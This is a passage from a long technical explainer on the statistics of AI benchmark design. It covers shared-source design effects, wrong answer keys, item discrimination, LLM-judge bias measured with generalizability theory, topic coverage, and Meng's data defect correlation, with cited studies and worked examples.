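Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of sources. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals based on these errors missed the true accuracy too often. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own difficulty had reliable coverage at every size. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from econometrics of at least about 50 sources, but many domain benchmarks have fewer documents.

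### Predicting the loss in advance

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checks whether the design effect can tell a builder, before the test is run, how much precision will be lost by using few sources. The first check used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems that a program generates from templates. A small mathematics model made 64 attempts at each of 20 variants of each of 250 templates. Qiu drew 1,000 mock evaluations from these results for each of four designs. Every evaluation had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem, so the designs differed only in the number of templates.

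| Design | Spread of scores (points) | Usual 95% intervals that contained the full-pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% |

The spread, which is the standard deviation of the score across the mock evaluations, more than tripled, while the usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design. The error bars on the ten-template test missed the true score about half the time, and a reader could not have known this from the error bars alone.

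With ρ = 0.74, the design effect for ten variants per template is 7.66, so those 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The simple formula predicts a spread 2.77 times that of the 100-template design. The measured ratio on held-out problems was 3.52. Those problems came from different original questions than the pilot data used to estimate ρ.

The gap comes from the small pool of templates. At one level of difficulty, the 100-template design used 30 of the 40 available templates in every sample. Samples that overlap so heavily give similar scores, which makes the baseline spread unusually small. Qiu's fuller formula accounts for the size of the pool and predicted a ratio of 3.49. A builder drawing ten templates from a much larger pool should still widen the ordinary interval by a factor of 2.8, since the ordinary standard error also ignores the size of the pool.

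Qiu's second check used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software faults come from 12 code repositories. Here ρ was only about 0.04, since tasks from one repository differ much more than variants of one template do. Even so, the effect of a low ρ grows with the number of questions from each source. Scores on 40 random tasks had a spread of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Qiu estimates that those 40 concentrated tasks are equivalent to about 26 random ones. With five tasks from each of eight repositories, the spread was slightly smaller than for random tasks.

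The pilot for this check needed no new data because the results of earlier systems were already public. Ten randomly chosen systems gave a prediction that the two-repository design would multiply the spread by 1.27. The median ratio for the other 119 systems was 1.25, so the prediction was good for a typical system. It was less accurate for individual systems, since the middle half of the ratios ran from 1.13 to 1.37.

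Pilot data are most useful when the test has very few sources. If all 40 tasks come from one repository, the results cannot show how much repositories differ. Intervals that Qiu built by resampling repositories never contained the true score in that design. Widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the pilot's design effect brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs of both benchmarks.

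The method worked less well for pass@16, a score that counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. The widened intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. A larger pilot helped somewhat, but Qiu could not determine how much of the shortfall came from noisy estimates and how much from the formula. Qiu advises marking such intervals as uncalibrated.

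### A good fit can mislead

The formula can predict the spread well even when shared sources did not cause it. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, whose mathematics problems have no source labels. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty and treated each group as a source. In one design, every mock test took all the problems from 12 of the groups. The formula predicted a spread 3.14 times the baseline, and the measured spread was 2.87 times the baseline. The correction raised the coverage of the intervals from 58% to 95%.

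The formula fit here because the mock tests had different mixes of questions, with more hard algebra in one than another, even though the problems in a group had no common source. When Qiu held the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. The formula will fit whenever a grouping explains part of the variance, whatever the reason. A builder who mistakes an uneven mix for shared sources may pay for new documents when fixing the number of easy and hard questions in each version of the test would have been enough.

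### More templates or more variants

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) directly compare adding templates with adding variants. They prepared 100 mathematics templates in each of 15 languages and generated 20 variants of each, making 30,000 questions. They then resampled the templates to see how using fewer would have affected a model's results in one language.

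| Templates, 20 variants each | Correlation with the full ranking of models | Standard error of one score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 7.26 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 5.13 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 1.00 (by definition) | 2.29 |

Ten templates nearly reproduce the ranking because the models are all tested on the same templates and differ widely in size, so many of the gaps between their scores are large. This result is little help to a buyer choosing between two models a couple of points apart.

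The scores themselves remain imprecise. If the 2,000 questions in one language were independent, the standard error could not exceed 1.1 points, but it is 2.29. Halving it would take about 400 templates. Going from five variants per template to ten lowers the error by 6%, and going from ten to 20 lowers it by another 3%. Even unlimited further variants would reduce the remaining error by no more than 3.4%, because differences between templates already account for 93% of the variance.

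Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that 100 templates with 20 variants each provide as much information as about 213 of the original, single-version questions. The variants still roughly doubled the information, but took twenty times as many questions to do it. That can be worthwhile when a program writes the variants automatically, as long as nobody reports the 2,000 questions as 2,000 independent measurements.

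These figures imply a ρ of about 0.4, compared with 0.74 in Qiu's experiment. Qiu's value is probably higher partly because he averaged 16 attempts at every problem, which reduces answer noise, so differences between templates make up a larger share of the variance. A published ρ is therefore a safe guide only for a similar model that answers each question a similar number of times.

### Benchmarks generated in bulk

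Domain benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because many of them draw a large number of questions from a modest set of documents. Templates produced most of FinanceBench's questions, and PolyBench uses them too. Suppose a program writes 200 questions about each of 50 documents. At ρ = 0.2, the 10,000 questions give about the same precision as 245 independent ones. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error is 2.9 points, while the ordinary formula gives 0.5.

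*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can choose the right repair or inspection when a sensor rule raises an alarm on a machine such as a boiler or chiller. A program turned 118 rules written by experts into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 5,180 ask for the most relevant action, or about 44 per rule. If a model's chance of success were the same for every rule, its accuracy would vary from rule to rule with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points, with models doing very well on some rules and very badly on others.

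Comparing the leaderboard's top two models question by question gives a p-value of 0.15, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. Comparing them rule by rule gives 0.51. None of the gaps among the four closest leading models was significant in the rule-by-rule comparison.

De Silva and colleagues put ρ at 0.896 and the effective number of questions at about 130. The second figure looks too low, because their rule-level intervals were on average 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones. That ratio implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ near 0.2 and an effective number of about 500. On either estimate, the effective number of questions is at most a tenth of the actual number.

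Builders can get more from each source by making its questions less alike. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, takes 15 instances from each of 150 templates. For the 92 templates that allow several lines of reasoning, it uses each line before repeating any, while the other 58 allow only one. The set still contained 61 pairs of near-duplicates, with the same wording and numbers within 5% of each other. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect extra variants to be more useful if they change a problem's structure as well as its names and numbers.

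Whether documents count as a sample depends on what the score is for. If the housing association's chatbot will only answer questions about its current 43 documents, and the test covers all of them in the right proportions, the choice of documents adds no random error. The variance between sources then drops out of Qiu's fuller formula, and further questions about each document keep reducing the error. But if the association wants to know how the chatbot will handle next year's notices, or a vendor wants to quote the score to other landlords, the 43 documents are a sample of a larger set. The limit of R/ρ then applies, and only new documents can raise it.

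## Errors that more questions do not remove

New documents can raise the effective number of questions, but they don't correct a wrong answer key. They also don't help if strong and weak models do equally well on the new questions, or if the scorer favors one model's style. If a builder adds questions of the same quality and marks them the same way, all of these problems stay roughly the same size.

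### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

Suppose the answer key gives last year's fees for 10 of the housing association's 200 questions. A chatbot that answers every question correctly scores 95%. If staff write 20,000 questions and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the chatbot still scores 95%.

| Questions | Expected score of a perfect model | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 90.7% to 99.3% |
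| 1,000 | 95% | 93.6% to 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 94.6% to 95.4% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 94.9% to 95.1% |

When errors in the answer key shift a model's score, adding questions only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong score. From about 20 questions on, the error from the answer key is larger than the standard error.

For a multiple-choice test with four options, let b be the share of wrong keys and p the model's true accuracy. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, its expected score is

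score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b/3

The second term is the credit a model gets when its mistake matches the key's. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 76.3%. The true gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 4b/3, so 3 points become 2.8. This loss is mild, since the better model still scores higher and detecting the smaller gap takes only about 15% more questions.

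Errors in the answer key can change the ranking of models if a model has learned them, which SuperGPQA suspected of several leading models. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is right on 97% of the correctly keyed questions and repeats every error in the key scores just over 97%. That lead could be due to chance on 100 questions and would be highly significant on 10,000, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the second model is better.

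If a question has two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a perfect model that picks between them evenly loses the mark half the time. If 10% of a test's questions are ambiguous in this way, the model's score would fall by 5 points on average.

*Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that wrong answers in the key limit the best achievable score on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam benchmark, to about 96%. It also cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the original MMLU contain errors.

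Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for flaws in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table gives some of their results, with both kinds of flaw combined.

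| Benchmark | Questions checked | Flawed | Share flawed | Share of models' apparent errors due to flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 47 | 19% | 77% |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 30 | 15% | 75% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 10% | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 9% | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0.7% | 5% |

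These counts are lower bounds, because a wrong answer key goes unnoticed if every model gives the same wrong answer. The paper's introduction gives the GSM8K figure as 5%, but its own count is 9%. On SVAMP, the average model seemed to fail about 19 questions but really failed about four. A buyer who needs a model that almost never makes simple mistakes could not have seen from the original scores how few questions the models really failed.

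Scores can exceed the calculated cap. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K even though 9% of the sample was flawed. A model can often pick the reading that the question's writer intended, and the answer may have been in its training data.

Flawed questions matter most when models score close together. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. In physics, experts re-graded part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, which widened GPT-5.6-Sol's lead from 0.3 points to 3.

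In a medical audit, by contrast, removing the flagged questions hardly changed the ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model checked 612 questions and flagged 125. Removing those 125 raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points, and the only change in the order was that two tied models separated. The share flagged is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because 552 of the 612 were questions on which the leading models disagreed or every model failed.

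The widest audit so far suggests that benchmarks in specialist fields have a higher share of flawed tasks than those in mathematics. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a major flaw, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The share was 41.5% in medicine, 38.4% in professional work and 13.2% in mathematics. Some of the flaws were missing information or software rather than wrong answer keys.

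These percentages are rough. On three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of an earlier version's findings exactly matched a listed fault. Some of the other findings were real but unlisted faults, and some were false alarms. The medical figure is therefore better evidence that builders should check their questions than that two in five questions are broken.

### Finding bad questions without reading them all

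Truong and colleagues use models' results to decide which questions experts should read. If a test measures one ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. A wrong answer key disrupts this pattern because it marks strong models wrong and some weak ones right. So the method averages the correlations between each question's results and those of every other question, and experts read the questions with the lowest averages first.

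Experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% of the 50 were flawed. Because these questions were chosen as likely to be flawed, that rate is a poor estimate of the share of flawed questions in a whole test. Two medical professionals reviewed the medical sets and found questions about missing photographs and an incorrect answer key, according to which blood lactate falls during intense exercise. In GSM8K, the method flagged 16 flawed questions that the earlier revision had missed.

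In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) look for wrong answer keys, faulty grading, ambiguity and questions that test the wrong skill. For each pair of questions, they fit the best increasing relationship between the two sets of results and measure how much of the variation it explains. They make this figure negative if the results move in opposite directions, then average over all pairs.

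On three AI benchmarks, this method ranked a random bad question as more suspicious than a random good one 86% to 91% of the time. Ordinary correlation did so 87% to 89% of the time, so the new method adds little on these benchmarks. Both ranges may be too high, because reviewers used a similar statistic to help find some of the known bad questions.

SuperGPQA's experts spent at least half an hour on each suspicious question, so reading 50 at that rate would take at least 25 hours. Writing another thousand questions would take far longer, and some of those would also have wrong answer keys. But Truong and colleagues recommend having results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations. The housing association has results from only two chatbots, so its staff would have to read the questions themselves.

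### Questions that do not separate models

Discrimination is how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A simple measure is the share of strong models that answer correctly minus the share of weak models that do. If nine out of ten strong models and three out of ten weak ones correctly answer a question about the notice period, its discrimination is 0.6. If all twenty answer correctly, it is zero.

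Test designers often describe a question with a curve instead:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A model one unit stronger has an 88% chance if a is 2 but only a 62% chance if a is 0.5. The curve flattens far from the difficulty, so even a question with a high a can't separate two models whose abilities are both well above its difficulty.

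Questions that both models get right waste money but do little other harm. Suppose staff add 200 easy questions, which both models answer correctly, to the earlier comparison of Models A and B. A's lead falls from 3 points to 1.5, and the standard error of the lead falls from 2.5 to 1.3. The lead is still about 1.2 standard errors, so the larger test is no better at showing which model is ahead.

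Questions that add only noise are worse. If the 200 new questions are true-or-false items so obscure that both models guess, A's expected lead is again 1.5 points, but its standard error rises to 2.8 points. The lead is then about half its standard error, so the 400 questions distinguish the models less well than the original 200 did.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. Every model got the same 17.3% of the questions right and the same 9.8% wrong, so over a quarter of the test hardly separated them. On another 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more by an average of 28 points.

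A reversal of this kind can have causes other than a bad question. When Hakim asked for short answers to the reversed questions, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 points, so much of the problem came from how they responded to the prompt. With so many questions, some reversals would also appear by chance.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers per question from each of six models, ordered from weakest to strongest. With Qwen3 models, results showed no upward trend from the weakest model to the strongest on 62% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Results ran against the order of the models on 48% to 58% of GPQA questions, depending on which six models they used, and on 4% to 8% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. They treat these results as a reason to review a question, not as proof that it is defective.

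### Signal and noise in model development

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmarks help developers choose between ways of training a model. Training several large models to compare them is expensive, so developers train small models on different collections of text and use the best collection to train the large model. A benchmark is useful for this if it ranks the collections in the same order with small models as with large ones. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections for which the two rankings agree.

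They define a benchmark's signal and noise as

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / mean score

The signal compares models trained with similar amounts of computation. This noise differs from the sampling error in the earlier sections because the questions stay fixed while the model changes from one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) to the next. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a model with about a billion parameters.

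Two benchmarks with almost the same signal can have quite different signal-to-noise ratios. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, had a signal of 0.056 and noise of 0.010, a ratio of 5.6. MMLU had a signal of 0.054 but noise of 0.004, a ratio of 13.5.

Heineman and colleagues tested the signal-to-noise ratio by using models with 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about a billion, across 25 collections of training text. The ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy and accounted for about 63% of the variation in accuracy between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well.

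They then drew random subsets of different sizes from six benchmarks. All six improved as the subsets grew to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. The largest benchmark had more than 30,000 questions, which a language model had written from Wikipedia articles using a method called AutoBencher. Its ratio began to level off at around 2,000 questions, and the full set was noisier than a 300-question subset of ARC-Easy, another school science test. A 1,000-question subset of ARC-Easy also had higher decision accuracy than the full MMLU, which is more than ten times as large.

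In two cases, selected parts of a benchmark gave higher decision accuracy than the whole. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, highest first. The top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On the AutoBencher set, the top six topics raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Each selection contained fewer than half of the questions in its full set. The gains may be smaller for models whose results were not used to choose the subjects, and a test of 16 MMLU subjects does not cover the other 41.

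Low ratios may partly reflect incorrect answer keys. Of 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is only weak evidence.

A different scoring rule can also make the same questions more useful. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of marking answers right or wrong. For models with about a billion parameters, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. These small models could rarely solve the problems, but the probabilities still showed which models were getting closer to solving them.

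The leveling-off occurs at 1,000 questions, close to the minimum Miller recommends, but it comes from changes during training rather than sampling error. A hospital choosing between commercial chatbots has no checkpoints to compare, but it can still learn from the experiment that 300 good questions may separate models better than 30,000 poor ones.

### When the scorer makes the mistake

A scorer can mark an answer incorrectly even when the question is useful and the key is correct. The automatic grader behind HELM, a public leaderboard, accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00" on GSM8K. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100, and grading caused about 28 of them. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists re-graded three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They traced 148 of the 152 cases they audited to the benchmark or its grader, and four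 to the models.

An LLM judge can recognize that $7 and $7.00 are the same answer, but it is also biased. Suppose it overrates long answers, and Model A's answers are long enough to get an extra half point out of five on most questions. A's average will be about half a point too high whether the test has 20 questions or 20,000.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures this effect with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Anand tested 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are general tests of open-ended answers, and from a fourth set that Anand had screened for discrimination. Nine LLM judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

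A score depends partly on how hard the question is and how strict the judge is. When all systems face the same questions and judges, these effects cancel out of the comparison. Five components remain:

| Component | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_s | Differences between the systems, which the test is meant to find | Nothing needs to |
| σ²_si | Some systems do better on particular questions | More questions |
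| σ²_sj | Some judges favor particular systems | More judges |
| σ²_sij | A judge favors a system on a particular question | More questions or judges |
| σ²_e | A judge scores the same answer differently on another run | More questions, judges or runs |

With n_i questions, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance of a system's average is

σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

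and the reliability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

The coefficient is 1 when all the variation in the systems' averages reflects real differences and 0 when none of it does. Researchers often treat 0.8 as adequate. The system-by-judge term, σ²_sj/n_j, does not contain the number of questions. With one judge and unlimited questions, every other error term disappears and the coefficient approaches a ceiling of

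σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

For MT-Bench, Anand's results imply a σ²_s of 0.044 and a σ²_sj of about 0.029. Putting these and the other components into the formulas gives the following figures for one judge and one run:

| Questions | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.47 |

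Increasing MT-Bench from its actual 80 questions to 3,000 lowers the minimum detectable difference by only 0.06 points. Anand calculates the minimum detectable difference as 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ), which gives about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. For the 80% chance used earlier, the figures would be about 1.4 times as large.

### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the evaluator would consider. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel and uses all nine as a check.

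| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The ceilings are for a single judge drawn from each panel, and the judge counts assume 30 questions and three runs. Three of the four sets can reach 0.8 with one current judge. MT-Bench's ceiling is just below 0.8, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above or below 0.8.

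An evaluator can average several judges into one score instead of reporting each separately. Averaging two or three judges reduced the system-by-judge variance almost exactly as the formula predicts. But judges from the same developer tend to share preferences. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so averaging two judges from one family may reduce the variance less than averaging two from different families.

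The best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls therefore changes as that number grows. For MT-Bench, Anand finds that the best use of 120 calls is 30 questions and four judges, and the best use of 1,080 calls is 108 questions and ten judges. A single run is enough in both cases.

### Changing how the judge scores

Better scoring instructions can help more than adding judges. Anand's main experiment used one general set of instructions for all four sets. In a second experiment, judges scored answers to MT-Bench prompts using the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. For the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges common to both experiments, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to three.

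Under the better instructions, one judge needs 77 questions to match the 0.75 reliability of two judges with 30 questions, and 209 to match the 0.78 of three judges with 30. A single judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of questions, because its maximum reliability is just below that.

Anand also tried pairwise scoring, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 24 questions, in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Judges that differ in how generously they mark can still agree on which of two answers is better.

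However, pairwise judges were also biased by the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. An evaluator who always puts the new model first would give it an advantage that more questions would not remove. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results balances this out but doubles the number of judge calls.

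Even with a ceiling near 1, one judge can miss small gaps between systems. The reliability coefficient is high in this experiment because the systems differ so much, winning between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 points at 500 questions and 9.8 at 805, and the components imply that adding questions can't bring it much below 9. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points, which is below that limit.

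### How far to trust the ceilings

Adding questions doesn't shrink the system-by-judge term. This follows from the algebra and would hold for any panel. The size of the ceilings is much less certain. They come from a single author, and the six main judges come from only two developers. The pairwise result is based on 11 systems because one lacked complete data. Arena-Hard contributed only 17 of its 500 questions.

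The choice of systems also matters. Some of the differences measured on MT-Bench are between prompts for the same model. When Anand counted only differences between models, which are what a buyer cares about, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

Human scorers also favor particular systems, as the three MedBench doctors did. On SummEval, an older test of summaries, Anand found that experts varied more than LLM judges in which systems they favored, relative to the differences between the systems.

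Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the last few additions of judges and articles did not improve it.

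## Precision and recall of a question set

A question set with a correct answer key and a fair scorer can still give a misleading score if it leaves out part of the field. Discussions of this problem often use the words precision and recall, which have three meanings in work on benchmarks.

### Three meanings of the words

Precision and recall can describe a model's answers. Suppose a question lists six repairs and asks which ones the landlord must pay for. Three are correct, and a model picks four, including two of the correct ones. Its precision is the share of its picks that are correct, 2/4 or 0.50, and its recall is the share of the correct repairs that it picked, 2/3 or 0.67.

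Chen and colleagues scored the 5,496 PolyBench questions that can have several correct answers this way. They also tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model searches a corpus and answers using the passages it finds. On the harder of these questions, RAG raised GPT-4's precision from 0.66 to 0.81 but lowered its recall from 0.72 to 0.64.

Statisticians use "precision" in another sense, for an estimate with a small standard error, even if the test leaves out much of the domain.

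The words can also describe the question set itself. Coverage recall is the share of the domain, weighted by importance, that the questions touch. Item precision is the share of the questions that are sound, meaning that they belong to the domain, have a correct key and do not repeat another question:

coverage recall = Σ w_t, summed over the topics touched

item precision = sound questions / all questions

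Here w_t is the weight of topic t, and the weights add up to 1. A topic counts as touched if at least one sound question is about it. Coverage recall is computed over topics and item precision over questions, so their average would have no clear meaning.

Chen and colleagues switch between these senses of precision and recall. They write that broad coverage ensures "semantic recall" and that removing redundancy improves precision, which they judge by how densely texts cluster rather than by counting topics. They also report the precision and recall of models' answers, but improving the question set gives no reason to expect either of those figures to rise.

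### When more coverage costs quality

Suppose a domain has 50 equally important topics. Experts write 200 questions, of which 190 are sound, and these touch 30 topics. A language model then generates 800 more, of which 600 are sound, and the combined set touches 45 topics. The table compares this with two other ways of extending the set.

| Question set | Questions | Sound | Topics touched | Coverage recall | Item precision |
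|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 190 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Original plus 800 generated | 1,000 | 790 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| The same, after review of the 800 | 810 | 760 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Original plus 80 planned | 280 | 266 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Generating questions raises recall by 0.30 and lowers precision by 0.16. It also leaves 210 unsound questions in the set, compared with 10 before.

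Review recovers most of the lost precision. The third row shows the result if reviewers catch 80% of the unsound questions, wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, and leave at least one sound question on every topic. At half an hour per question, the review would take 400 hours.

A topic plan avoids the trade-off with less work. In the last row, experts write four questions on each of the 20 missing topics, and 95% of these are sound, as in the original set. Even at two hours per question, writing all 80 takes 160 hours.

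The original set has low recall mainly because its questions are heavily concentrated on some topics, not because the set is too small. Its 200 questions reach only 30 of the 50 topics. If questions were assigned to topics at random, 200 would reach about 49 topics, and even 50 would reach about 32. Perhaps the writers kept to the documents they knew best.

The trade-off is unavoidable when the builder can't get sound questions on the missing topics within budget. There may be no expert on a rare disease, or experts may disagree on the right answer. The trade-off is also hard to avoid when nobody has listed the topics, because the writers don't know which ones are missing.

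Review can also reduce coverage if it removes more questions from some topics than from others. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark made by transforming existing questions, reports that its coverage depends on which questions could be transformed and then passed validation. It has 105 questions on language and culture but only two on labor and employment. Reviewers can prevent such gaps by counting the remaining questions on each topic and asking for replacements.

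### How missing topics bias the score

Suppose a model's accuracy is 85% on the 60% of a domain that a test covers and 60% on the rest. Its true accuracy over the domain is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60, or 75%, but the test will report about 85%. In general,

bias = (1 − coverage recall) × (accuracy on covered topics − accuracy on missing topics)

when the questions follow the weights of the covered topics. The number of questions does not appear in this formula. With 200 questions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90% and already excludes the true 75%. With 20,000, it runs from 84.5% to 85.5%.

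The bias disappears if the model does equally well on the missing topics, but a builder who hasn't tested them can't know whether it does. The bias can also reverse a ranking. A second model that scores 80% on the covered topics and 75% on the missing ones has a true accuracy of 78%, which is 3 points higher than the first model's, but it scores 5 points lower on the test. Giving both models the same questions doesn't prevent this, because the gap in coverage raises their scores by different amounts.

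A question set can cover most topics and still give a biased score if it has too few questions on some of them. Suppose 10% of the sound questions in the 1,000-question set are about the 15 new topics, and the model's accuracy on those is 60%. A simple average over the sound questions gives 82.5%, still far above the true 75%, even though coverage recall is 0.90. If the evaluator first averages within each topic and then across topics, the score falls to 76.7%. The standard error rises from about 1.3 to 2.0 points, because the few questions on the new topics now count for more, but this increase is small compared with the almost 6 points of bias removed. Weighting cannot make up for the five topics that have no questions.

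Gaps like these exist in widely used benchmarks. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user describes a task in plain words, and the tool returns the most similar questions. When the task was to write a function, an LLM judge rated 87% of the returned questions as relevant for Python, 35% for JavaScript and 10% for Go. When the task was to write a story, it rated 76% as relevant for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction.

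These figures are shares of the questions returned, so they don't measure how many such questions exist. The judge's rankings also agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human reviewers. But a plain keyword search found the same pattern, so a company that works in Go probably can't learn much from a high "programming" score on these suites.

### A huge sample worth a few hundred cases

Survey researchers face the same problem when some kinds of people are more likely to respond than others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error:

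sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. ρ, which stood for similarity within a source in the discussion of shared documents, is now the data defect correlation. This is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity and a variable that is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else.

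The formula follows from writing the sample average as the population average of (indicator × quantity), divided by f. Subtracting the population average of the quantity leaves the covariance of the indicator and the quantity, divided by f. The indicator has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the formula.

A simple random sample of m people has a mean squared error of about σ²/m when the population is large. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's formula gives the size of the random sample that would be just as accurate:

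m ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng applied this to the 2016 presidential election in the United States. He imagined pooling enough polls to reach 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Data from a large election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, m is (0.01/0.99) / 0.000025, or about 400.

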